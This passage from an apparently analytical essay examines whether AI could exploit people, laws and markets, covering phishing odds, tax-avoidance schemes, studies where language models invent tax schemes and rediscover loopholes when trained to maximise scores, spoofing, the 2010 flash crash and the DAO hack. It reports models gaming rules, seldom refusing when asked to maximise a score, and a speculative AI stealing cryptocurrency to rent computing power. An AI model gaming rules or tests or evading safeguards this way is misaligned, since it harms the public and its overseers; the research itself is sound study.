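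Armstrong's test is whether the outcome of a conversation depends on what is true or only on what the persuader wants. This partly supplies the norm that Ginis and Klein find missing. Today's models are nowhere near able to convince every person of every claim, but an average shift of ten points towards an assigned position, with accuracy falling as persuasion rises, is a step towards that ability.

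### Taking someone over

Evidence about Armstrong's third sense comes mostly from groups accused of brainwashing. In 1979, the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church, or "Moonies", near London. Around nine in ten never joined, despite being a captive audience under sustained pressure for days, and most of those who joined left within two years. The recruiters did keep a few committed members, which may be enough for a group that wants only a few.

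It would be unethical to run an experiment in which an AI tries to take over somebody's life, but researchers have used adversarial images to test more safely whether the brain accepts anything like a malformed request. An adversarial image is an ordinary photograph with a faint pattern added. A computer calculates the pattern so that an image-recognition network will mistake, say, a cat for a dog, often with great confidence.

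In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people images altered to fool neural networks for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. The added patterns caused more mistakes than the same patterns turned upside down, so noise alone didn't explain the mistakes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither version looked like a cat, but people were slightly more likely than chance to pick the one designed to make a network label it a cat.

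This fits the commenter's claim that people are more robust than software, since a pattern that completely fools a network only slightly affects a person. But the comparison is unfair to the attacker, because the researchers calculated their patterns using the internal workings of artificial networks, and nobody has that access to a human brain. It is rather surprising that patterns designed for machines affected people at all. Patterns designed for people might have a larger effect, but we can't tell from these experiments how much larger.

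Attackers have some substitutes for a copy of the brain. Ginis and Klein describe clickbait, scams and the mass testing of web pages as brute-force attacks on the mind, which people refine by trial and error on whole populations. Ginis and Klein expect new systems to predict which message will work on whom, and why. If AI models become good at imitating particular people, an attacker could rehearse a conversation privately. So far, though, neither mass testing nor AI has produced a message that takes control of whoever reads it.

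### One person in a thousand

It is hard to influence one chosen person reliably, because people differ, remember being cheated, warn one another and grow suspicious. But a message that fails on most people may still work on someone who is tired, distracted or unusually trusting, and some attacks need only one such person.

Suppose an attacker contacts 5,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing what the attacker wants, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does it is

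1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A method that fails 999 times in 1,000 is therefore almost certain to succeed at least once. One success is enough to get an employee's password, but five extra votes make almost no difference to an attacker trying to win an election, who needs a shift in the average like those in the persuasion experiments.

Now suppose that some people report the attempt. The attacker contacts one person at a time, and each either gives in with probability s, reports the attempt with probability r, or ignores it. The first report ends the campaign. With n targets, the chance of success is

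P(success) = s / (s + r) × (1 − (1 − s − r)ⁿ)

The first part is the chance that, when somebody finally does something other than ignore the message, that person gives in. The second part is the chance that somebody does so before the list runs out. With s = 0.1% and n = 5,000, and some illustrative reporting rates, the results are:

| Chance that a target reports the attempt (r) | Chance that the campaign succeeds |
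|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

If one person in 100 reports the message, the attacker's chance of success falls from near certainty to about one in 11. This chance depends on how often people report the message compared with how often they give in, so an organisation may gain more by making reporting easy and acting on reports than by trying to train every employee to resist.

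The attacker can respond by sending all 5,000 messages at once. The chance of at least one success then returns to 99%, and reports can only limit the damage afterwards. If the attacker sends batches of 500 instead, the first batch has about a 39% chance of success, but at a reporting rate of 1%, somebody will almost certainly have raised the alarm before the second. Phishing emails are easy to send in bulk. A long friendship with a laboratory technician would be harder to rush, though an AI could conduct thousands of such friendships in parallel.

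Reports also have to reach the people who can use them. If the 5,000 targets work for 5,000 different companies, a warning at one doesn't help the rest unless the companies share it. People can also report only what they notice. Someone whose money has vanished knows something went wrong, but Ginis and Klein argue that someone whose opinion has shifted usually justifies the change afterwards, if they notice it at all, so r may be close to zero for persuasion. However, a persuasion campaign big enough to swing a country is harder to hide, and its political opponents have a strong reason to look for it.

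The assumption of independence matters too. Suppose the attacker sends everyone the same message, and that one in ten of the messages they might write would fool 1% of people while the rest would fool nobody. The average success rate per person is still 0.1%, but the campaign now has only about a 10% chance of success, because a bad message fails with every target. Writing a different message for each target brings the chance back towards 99%. So tailoring helps an attacker even when it doesn't make the average message more convincing. It also makes warnings less useful, since the email an employee warns colleagues about will differ from the ones they receive.

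An attacker's odds are worse when they have to fool particular people. If a payment needs the approval of two specific managers, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling both is one in a million. An attacker who tried this at 5,000 companies with the same arrangement would have only a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

That protection depends on the two managers judging separately. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent $25 million to criminals after a video call about payments. The colleagues on the call were all AI-generated fakes. The employee had reportedly been wary of the original message, but seeing familiar colleagues on the call removed the doubt.

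## Laws and institutions: written rules and the people who interpret them

Premise 2 is hardest to believe about institutions, because they publish their rules. Anyone can read a country's tax code, and companies have long paid lawyers to find uses for it that the legislature never intended. The objector has to argue instead that institutions differ from software because a judge or tax official can refuse a reading that fits the words of a rule but defeats its purpose, whereas a processor carries out whatever instructions it receives.

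### The Double Irish

In his Belfer Center essay, Schneier compares the tax code to a program that takes a year's financial information and works out the tax due. The American code has about 2,600 pages of statutes, or about 70,000 with regulations and rulings, and much of its complexity comes from how its parts interact. His main example, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", used the laws of several countries at once.

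Google's version worked roughly like this:

1. The American parent licensed its technology to a company that it had registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda. American law treated this company as Irish because of where it was registered. Irish law treated it as Bermudan because of where its managers were. Bermuda had no tax on company profits.
2. Another Irish company sold advertising to customers abroad and collected the money.
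3. The sales company paid most of its profits away as royalties for the technology, which left little for Ireland to tax at 12.5%.
4. Ireland would have taxed royalties that went straight to Bermuda, so the sales company sent them through a Dutch company. Ireland didn't tax royalties going to another EU country, and the Netherlands didn't tax royalties going to Bermuda.

The United States normally taxed a parent company immediately on royalties that its foreign subsidiaries received. But from 1997, a company could tick a box on a form to make the American authorities ignore a subsidiary's separate existence. If the company ticked the right boxes, the royalties looked like money moving within a single company.

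Dutch filings show that Google moved €19.9 billion of income to Bermuda this way in 2017, which is not the amount of tax it saved. Schneier's figure of nearly $200 billion for 2017 covers every kind of tax avoidance by American companies.

Apple was using a version of the scheme by the late 1980s. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) saw the problem with the box-ticking rule almost at once. In January 1998 it announced plans to stop companies using the rule in this way, but withdrew them within months after companies and members of Congress objected. In 2006, Congress wrote a similar exemption into statute. Schneier describes this kind of outcome in Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, where he points out that the people who run a system sometimes adopt a hack and make it normal. Ireland closed the scheme to new companies in 2015 and gave existing users until the end of 2020.

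The scheme survived for more than 20 years after officials noticed the problem. In the step model's terms, detection was nearly perfect, but the model assumes that whoever notices an attack can stop it. In this case, the beneficiaries could lobby the people who had to respond.

Not all the gains were permanent. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Apple to pay Ireland up to €13 billion in back taxes over a related arrangement, and the EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024. Some of that tax dated from 2003, about two decades before the court's ruling.

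### Why some loopholes close quickly

The tax law that President Trump signed on 22 December 2017 limited how much state and local tax people could deduct from their income, starting in 2018. Homeowners rushed to pay their 2018 property taxes before the new year. On 27 December the IRS announced that an early payment counted only if the local authority had already assessed the tax, which ruled out most of these payments.

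The IRS could respond in five days because it only had to explain existing rules. Closing a loophole takes longer when it requires a new statute, even if nobody defends the loophole. For example, a drafting error in the same law left bereaved military families with surprise bills. Congress repealed the provision in December 2019, two years after passing it, although Schneier wrote in 2021 that Congress still hadn't fixed it.

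### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Volkswagen exploited an emissions test that regulators ran in a laboratory, using a published routine that hardly varied. The company's engineers wrote software that detected the routine from clues such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

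This gamed the test, but American rules specifically forbid such software, so regulators needed no clever interpretation once they knew what was happening. They didn't know for years: the first of these cars went on sale in the United States in 2008, and the company confessed in 2015, after scientists at West Virginia University had tested its cars on the road. The company has since paid more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and other costs, and the EU has added road tests to its approval process.

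A judge can reject a bad reading of a law only when somebody brings the case to court. Schneier worries that an AI told to maximise a car's performance and pass the emissions test might find Volkswagen's trick by itself, and that the AI's owners would be pleased with the result and never learn how it worked.

### Judges who look past the words

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that every legal system needs interpreters because general rules have an "open texture", meaning that their words fit some cases clearly and others doubtfully. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly bans cars, but it may or may not ban bicycles, roller skates or a child's toy car. The people who wrote the rule couldn't foresee every case, and they hadn't decided what they wanted in the cases they didn't foresee.

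Hart's critic Lon Fuller asked whether a rule against vehicles in the park would exclude a working army truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule probably would not have wanted to keep it out. Fuller's example is closer to an exploit, because exploits often rely on words whose meaning is clear.

Evelyn Gregory, the taxpayer in the American case *Gregory v. Helvering*, owned a company that held shares worth about $133,000 in another company. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed income tax on a dividend. Instead, in September 1928, she set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, dissolved the new company within days, and received the shares herself. She then sold them and reported only a capital gain, which was taxed less. The statute exempted transfers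 that were part of a corporate "reorganization", and her steps matched the statute's definition of one.

A tax tribunal accepted this, but the appeal court did not. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court in January 1935, because the new company had no purpose except to avoid tax.

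American courts developed the economic substance doctrine from this and later cases, and Congress wrote it into law in 2010. A transaction counts for tax purposes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects and the taxpayer has a substantial reason for it other than saving federal income tax. Other countries have general anti-avoidance rules, which let tax authorities cancel the benefit of a scheme even if it complies with every specific provision. Britain's rule, introduced in 2013, applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

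Programmers have nothing like this. A rule such as "ignore any input that follows these instructions but defeats their purpose" would be useless to an ordinary processor, and a similar rule works in law only because people apply it.

### How often refusal works

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. Its Supreme Court decided six cases under the rule between 2005 and 2023, and the government won four. Each case took at least eight years from the transaction to the final judgment. The most recent case concerned a deal, begun in 2008, in which a company sold investors the use of its old tax losses. The deal was designed to fall just short of the legal definition of a change of control. The government won in 2023.

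Four out of six is a poor guide to how well the rule works. Taxpayers with hopeless cases tend to settle, and officials drop weak ones, so the highest court mostly hears close cases. The rule also deters people who never appear in any court record.

How much it deters them depends on whether the authorities look. Suppose a scheme saves some amount of tax. The authority examines it with probability a, a court then rejects it with probability c, and a taxpayer who loses has to pay the tax plus a penalty at rate π. Ignoring interest and fees, the share of the saving that the taxpayer can expect to keep is

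share kept = 1 − a × c × (1 + π)

| Chance of examination (a) | Chance that the court rejects the scheme (c) | Share kept, with a 20% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 90% | 46% |
| 100% | 90% | −8% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% |

A tax scheme that would lose nine times in ten when examined is still attractive if the authority examines only one scheme in ten. Without a penalty, it is worth trying even when examination is certain, because the worst outcome is paying the tax that was due anyway. Canada's rule had no penalty of its own until 2024. So interpreters protect the tax system well against the schemes they see if the penalty for losing is large enough, but the table doesn't show how many schemes they see.

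### Contracts with gaps

Private agreements have the same problem as statutes. Economists including Oliver Hart call contracts incomplete because the parties can't foresee or describe everything that might happen. In this theory, much depends on who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out.

In 2016 J.Crew, an American clothing retailer with heavy debts, used gaps between two clauses of a loan agreement to move trademarks worth about $250 million out of its lenders' reach. One clause let it transfer a limited amount of property to certain foreign subsidiaries. The other let those subsidiaries pass it on to companies that the lenders had no claim on. J.Crew then used the trademarks to refinance other debts. Some lenders sued, and most of them settled. Many later loan agreements contain a clause to prevent such transfers, which lawyers call a "J.Crew blocker".

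Interpretation helped the lenders less than it helped the tax authority in Gregory's case. Courts usually hold large companies to the words they signed, since both sides had lawyers and could have written something else. The *Scott Shapiro Interview*, a set of course notes on the views of the Yale legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, uses J.Crew as its example of what AI could speed up. Lawyers have always searched contracts for openings like this one, and software could search far more contracts.

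*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's goals to an incomplete contract. Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and shared norms fill those gaps. An AI that pursues only its written goal has nothing to fill the gaps in that goal.

### Does ambiguity protect or expose?

Schneier's claims that ambiguity creates loopholes and that it hinders AI hackers are compatible if they concern different searchers. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) gives "gift" as an example of a term that tax statutes leave vague on purpose. A program that needs an exact definition can't interpret the term, but a lawyer whose client has received a suspiciously large sum from a business partner can use the vagueness to argue that the money was a gift.

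Programs that need exact definitions still have trouble with legal rules. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles translated some tax rules into formal logic and let simulated taxpayers explore what the rules allowed. They report in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) that this can expose avoidance schemes, but that translation is the main bottleneck because even large language models did it badly. In *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (2024), Lawsky favours translating much of tax law into code that computers can run, but doubts that the law could ever be entirely code. Shapiro's company does something similar for employee benefits, where the rules resemble code. He thinks using the same method would be a mistake for questions such as negligence or due process, which have no neat list of conditions.

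The claims conflict once a single system can both interpret undefined terms and search for cases that might fit them. For example, a language model can interpret the word "gift" without a definition, look for transactions that might count as gifts, and argue that they do.

Ambiguity still makes the result uncertain for the attacker. A precise rule with a mistake in it gives the same result every time, whereas a vague one gives the attacker an argument that a judge may reject. Vague rules probably contain more exploits than precise ones, but each is less dependable. Whether number or dependability matters more depends on the attacker. A company that wants to lower its tax bill can try 20 doubtful schemes and keep the ones that survive. Someone who needs a particular court to rule a particular way by a set date would much prefer a clear mistake in a precise rule.

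### Language models as tax advisers

In 2022, the article *Shelter Check* proposed using AI to search tax law for avoidance schemes so that governments could close them first. Language models could not yet do this, but the article warned of a "huge, silent hit to the treasury" if large accounting or law firms developed the technology before governments did.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether that had changed. They wrote out 36 known American tax schemes step by step, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Each scheme took a tax expert at least nine hours to write out, because the public descriptions omit the details needed to copy it.

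In the hardest test, a model received only the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and had to invent a scheme. In 11 of 36 cases, OpenAI's o1-preview produced one that an expert judged workable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in seven. Three newer models also tried to fill in a single missing step of a known scheme, and the best got the step exactly right slightly over half the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do considerably better.

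One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of investments arranged so that one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of a fund that holds a straddle, and one half is down $100 while the other is up $100. The fund sells the losing half, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss to report. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning half, and the taxpayer reports a gain of only $10. The taxpayer therefore reports a net loss of $80, even though the two investments cancelled out. Congress had restricted straddles, but the scheme avoids those restrictions because the fund sells both halves within one tax year.

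The expert gave this scheme the top grade, meaning that it worked legally under the authorities supplied. Yet in a later article, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), the same researchers called it "probably a loser in court" and said taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS. The model had found a scheme that the written rules seemed to allow, but the interpreters the objection relies on would probably reject it. The scheme could still be useful to a taxpayer who expects no audit. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many schemes people use are good enough to avoid penalties but would fail if a court examined them.

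The models were much worse at recognising bad schemes. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme could not work, then asked the models whether it was at least arguable. An expert would have said no every time. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 as arguable, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. When models graded whole schemes, their rankings correlated only loosely with the expert's, at between 0.30 and 0.48 for these three, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

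Slow feedback is an obstacle to automated search for loopholes. Someone attacking a server learns within a second whether an exploit works, while a taxpayer may wait ten years to learn whether a tax scheme does. Until a model can judge schemes reliably, a person has to check its output, and many of the people able to do that charge over $1,000 an hour. However, a model that predicted judges' decisions well would remove most of this obstacle, and the models the researchers tested are now old.

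### Rediscovering old loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would find loopholes that nobody had told it to look for. They collected 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents, in which people had found loopholes that were later closed. They then removed the fixes. A small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and wrote plans to get the best outcome. Another AI model simulated the consequences and scored the plans, and training rewarded higher scores. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and continued.

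They also tested 20 sets of rules with planted loopholes, and the same 20 rewritten as the laws of invented worlds. The figures show how many of the known loopholes the model found.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts without training | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Training on the scores | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Training helped by seven or eight points on the first two sets and hurt on the last. Most of the ability was already in the model. Some of it must have been memory, because the model's plan for cheap flights included booking a connecting flight and leaving at the connection, a trick travel websites have explained for years. The plan also advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final destination. It matched nine of the airline's ten later rule changes. Memory doesn't easily explain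 the results in the invented worlds, though, where a model that had never seen the rules still found more than half of the loopholes.

The experiment had no judge. The simulated institutions could respond only by adding rules, and many of those rules banned a particular plan without addressing why it worked. When Liu and colleagues continued the process for 100 rounds on five sets of rules, the model was still finding loopholes at the end. One would expect roughly the same of a tax system that had specific provisions but no *Gregory v. Helvering*. A general anti-avoidance rule avoids this repeated patching because it doesn't have to describe the next scheme.

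The models' built-in safeguards did little. Models often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when the task was to maximise a score. When asked to review its own plans, the trained model identified only 37% of its loopholes as exploitative. The post *can we rely on law* suggests that, because such a small model achieved these results, finding loopholes may soon become much cheaper.

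### When courts keep to the letter

Interpreters sometimes insist on a literal reading. The German constitution requires every government regulation to cite the statute that authorises it, and any provision the cited statute doesn't cover is void. In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) used language models to look for regulations that break this requirement. They say they found a substantial number of previously unrecorded flaws in German law and published only those they considered fairly harmless.

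A regulation of July 2026 made the working papers of a medical advisory council confidential. The government cited subsection 1 of the relevant law, but its power to make rules about the council comes from subsection 1a. The confidentiality rule may therefore be void, and someone could use this to demand the papers. A court might still uphold the rule, since subsection 1a itself requires the government to put such rules "in the regulation under subsection 1". The government could also reissue the rule with the right citation.

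Ringe and Folkerts accept that courts absorb most exploits through interpretation. But drafting errors have had consequences before. In 2020, Germany introduced tougher driving bans for speeding, and within about two months the states stopped applying them because the regulation did not cite one of the provisions it relied on. New penalties did not take effect until November 2021. Nobody doubted what the government had meant, but the citation requirement exists to keep governments within their powers, and it would be worthless if courts overlooked every mistake. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, calls the German research early but has no doubt that more is coming.

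Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, worry about legal flaws that cause serious disruption immediately, before any court has considered them. Such a flaw would bypass the slow, careful interpretation that the objection relies on. Their case study is Australia in 2017. The constitution bars citizens of other countries from sitting in parliament, and several members discovered that they had unknowingly inherited a second citizenship. Two senators resigned in July. In October the High Court refused to make an exception for people who hadn't known, and disqualified five members, including the deputy prime minister. The government temporarily lost its majority of one in the lower house.

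The example is weaker than it first appears. The rule was no secret, since the same court had applied it in 1992, and the most damaging disqualification came only after litigation. Australia also coped, with the deputy prime minister giving up his foreign citizenship and winning back his seat in December. Still, anyone with access to genealogical records could have found the affected members years earlier and saved the list for a close vote.

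### Who searches first

A government can use the same search to test its laws before passing them. Schneier expects this to favour defenders in the long run, after a dangerous period in which old laws are still full of undiscovered flaws. The experiments partly support this, because even a small model found over half of the historical loopholes by reading the rules. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given all 36 of their schemes to IRS researchers and published only five.

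Tax authorities' known uses of AI are mostly routine. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* describes tools that route mail, answer employees' questions and flag possible fraud. The IRS also uses machine learning to choose which returns to audit. But its workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026), and its research group lost 63 people who had worked on AI.

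Firms have little reason to announce that they are searching for loopholes, so the lack of well-documented cases doesn't show that they aren't searching. Their use of AI could also weaken one of the authorities' better defences. The IRS publishes a list of abusive tax schemes and requires taxpayers to report anything substantially similar. This has worked because schemes were expensive to design, so promoters sold the same one to hundreds of clients. If an AI can design a different scheme for each client, fewer schemes will resemble those on the list. The economic substance doctrine would still apply to all of them, but officials would have to find and argue each case separately.

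## Markets, from supervised exchanges to finance run by code

Traders usually learn within seconds whether a scheme works, while taxpayers can wait ten years. Markets also allow a rough comparison between rules interpreted by people and rules carried out by code, because similar trading and borrowing takes place under both. The staff of a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel a sale, while some cryptocurrency programs pay out automatically and were meant to be impossible to overrule. If human interpreters protect institutions, exploits should be larger and harder to undo in markets without them.

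### Spoofing

An exchange's order book lists everyone's current offers to buy and sell. Spoofing means placing orders that you intend to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Suppose the book for a share looks like this:

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
| $10.05 | | 5,000 (fake) |
| $10.02 | | 100 |
| $10.01 | | 100 |
| $9.99 | 100 | |
| $9.98 | 100 | |

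Without the fake order, the book is balanced, with 200 shares wanted and 200 for sale. With it, buyers account for less than 4% of the shares in the book. Other traders therefore expect the price to fall, so the buyers withdraw and some sellers lower their prices. The fake order is never the cheapest, so nobody accepts it. The spoofer buys at $9.97, cancels the fake order, and sells when the price returns to $10.00.

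The spoofer exploits a regularity. Traders watch the balance of buy and sell orders because it often predicts the next price, and many have programs that react to it automatically. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) models this and finds that spoofing is more likely to be profitable when prices react more strongly to an imbalance in orders.

The exchange's computer accepts all of these messages because it lets everyone place and cancel orders, and even honest fast traders cancel most of theirs. An American law of July 2010 bans spoofing, which it defines by the trader's intention to cancel, and investigators have to infer that intention from patterns of behaviour.

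### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points, most of it in under five minutes, and recovered nearly all of it in the next 15 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets.

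It traces the crash to one large sale in a nervous market. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A program sold them at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, took many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, for instance, the program would go from selling 900 a minute to 3,600, even if no new buyers had arrived.

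By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of that morning's number. The exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the contract fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

Some individual share prices moved much more strangely, with Accenture, a consulting firm, going from about $40 to one cent and back in four minutes, and Apple briefly trading at nearly $100,000. These prices came from stub quotes, which are absurd offers that dealers never expect anyone to accept. Some dealers used them to meet a duty to offer prices at all times. This gamed the rule, but it did no visible harm until every sensible offer had disappeared.

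### Did a spoofer cause it?

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his bedroom in his parents' London house. American prosecutors said his spoofing had contributed to the crash. Hedgeweek describes a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the cheapest genuine offer, and moved them whenever the market moved. The program ran for more than two hours on the day of the crash, according to the National Law Review.

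Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and the CFTC sought more than $38 million in penalties and repayments. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in jail and had helped the government find other spoofers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports.

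The court order in the CFTC's case found that Sarao's orders contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and the CFTC links that imbalance to the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every order at intervals of a thousandth of a second and found that imbalances far from the current price had little or no relation to the price changes that followed. They think the mutual fund's sale and market conditions that day are enough to explain the crash.

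They also admit that nobody can rerun the day without Sarao, or read the code of all the trading programs involved. If some of those programs were reacting to distant orders, his orders might have mattered. His guilty plea doesn't help much, because he didn't know how other people's programs worked either.

Sources also disagree about the high-frequency traders' role. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the traders didn't start the crash but made it worse by rushing to take the last contracts available at each price. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

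The dispute matters a good deal to the objection because, if the prosecutors are right, one man with a computer helped to erase about $1 trillion in share values for a few minutes. But he made only about $880,000 that day, and he could not have planned the crash. Aldrich and colleagues argue that it was unforeseeable even if it would not have happened without him. On either account, the episode is stronger evidence that markets can break than that an attacker can choose when and how to break them. Ordinary spoofing can profit from much smaller price moves. A single price step in the E-mini was worth $12.50 a contract, so a trader with 1,000 contracts gained $12,500 from the smallest possible move. Sarao made about $12 million this way over roughly five years.

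### Pauses and cancelled trades

After the market closed on the day of the crash, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had been made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. If a share was trading at $40 at 2:40, someone who then sold it for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many more trades at very low prices stood.

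Officials chose the 60% threshold that evening, so neither a smart attacker nor an honest trader could have looked it up beforehand. Buying during a panic helps to stop it, but traders are less likely to buy if an official may later cancel the purchase. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* reports that regulators afterwards made the cancellation rules more uniform and abolished stub quotes.

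They also extended circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange had briefly stopped trading while its rivals carried on, which sent them more sell orders. The new pauses for individual shares applied to every exchange at once. Kirilenko and colleagues favour such pauses because they give buyers time to return and stop fast traders from racing one another.

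The five-second pause is the best evidence for this idea, but it may not fully explain the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades had been reaching the market later and later during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and the recovery started straight afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could finally tell which prices were old.

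A circuit breaker is itself a published rule that people can react to. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading when an index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On its fourth day, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the session lasted less than half an hour. The government suspended the rule that night.

Human discretion also has drawbacks. In March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours, to above $100,000 a tonne. The exchange cancelled about $12 billion of trades, which rescued companies that had bet on the price falling and deprived others of large profits. Two trading firms sued the exchange and lost. People with the power to cancel trades on this scale are obvious targets for lobbying, deception and threats.

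### Have rivals already taken the easy gains?

Competition among traders is another reason to doubt that an AI would find much to exploit in markets. If traders could tell that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would rise today instead. Thousands of skilled people are searching for easy profits, so those profits should not last.

One sceptic has extended this to software, in reply to a story in which an AI infects computers, steals from a cryptocurrency and rents computing power with the proceeds. The sceptic argues that criminals with more time and skill have already infected the machines that are easy to infect, and that by the time a general-purpose AI can find new exploits, specialised programs will already have found them. Every exploit that becomes known also leads to a repair, so the sceptic expects the danger to grow gradually.

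People who know the security business objected strongly. Companies buy unknown software flaws and sell them to governments, which keep them secret so they can keep using them. Buying an underpriced share raises its price and closes the gap, but using a software flaw doesn't close it, so a flaw that someone has already found may still be available to the next attacker.

The critics added that an AI that can break into a system can't necessarily repair it for the same money, and that the owner may not have an equally good AI or think it worth paying for. A laboratory's newest model may also be ahead of everyone else's for a while. The sceptic asked how people can still use online banks if attackers have such an advantage. He or she also pointed out that large sums of stolen cryptocurrency are hard to spend because exchanges and cloud companies check who their customers are. One reply was that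 an AI could hire people to attend the meetings.

Later events have supported the critics on software. The PHP flaws of October 2026 had survived for decades in some of the world's most widely used code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview attacked a known browser flaw using a method that two human experts had discussed and dismissed as too complicated. Nobody had done this before because it would have taken too much effort.

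The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information, because then nobody would earn anything by collecting it. Some profit has to remain, roughly enough to pay for the search. A new kind of searcher with lower costs would therefore find gains that weren't worth pursuing for anyone else, until rivals caught up. So the sceptic's argument is reasonable for an AI that is no better or cheaper than its competitors, but much weaker for one that is better or cheaper.

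### The DAO

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single owner controls it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Enthusiasts say that "code is law", meaning that users have agreed to whatever the program allows.

The DAO was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Its website stated that the code set the terms and that no explanation in ordinary language could change them. By the end of May 2016, the fund had raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency.

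The fund let investors withdraw their share, but it sent the money before it updated its record of what they owned. A payment in ether can trigger the recipient's program, and that program could request another withdrawal. An attacker who owned 10 ether could receive 10, request another withdrawal while the record still showed 10, and receive 10 more. After 20 payments, the attacker would have 200 ether.

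On 17 June 2016, someone used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said that the code permitted the withdrawals and threatened legal action against anyone who reversed them.

The fund's rules happened to hold the money in a separate account for several weeks before anyone could spend it. Ethereum's developers used the time to propose a change to the ledger that would move the ether to a new contract for refunds. Most of the people running the network's computers adopted the change on 20 July. A minority refused and kept using the unaltered ledger as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

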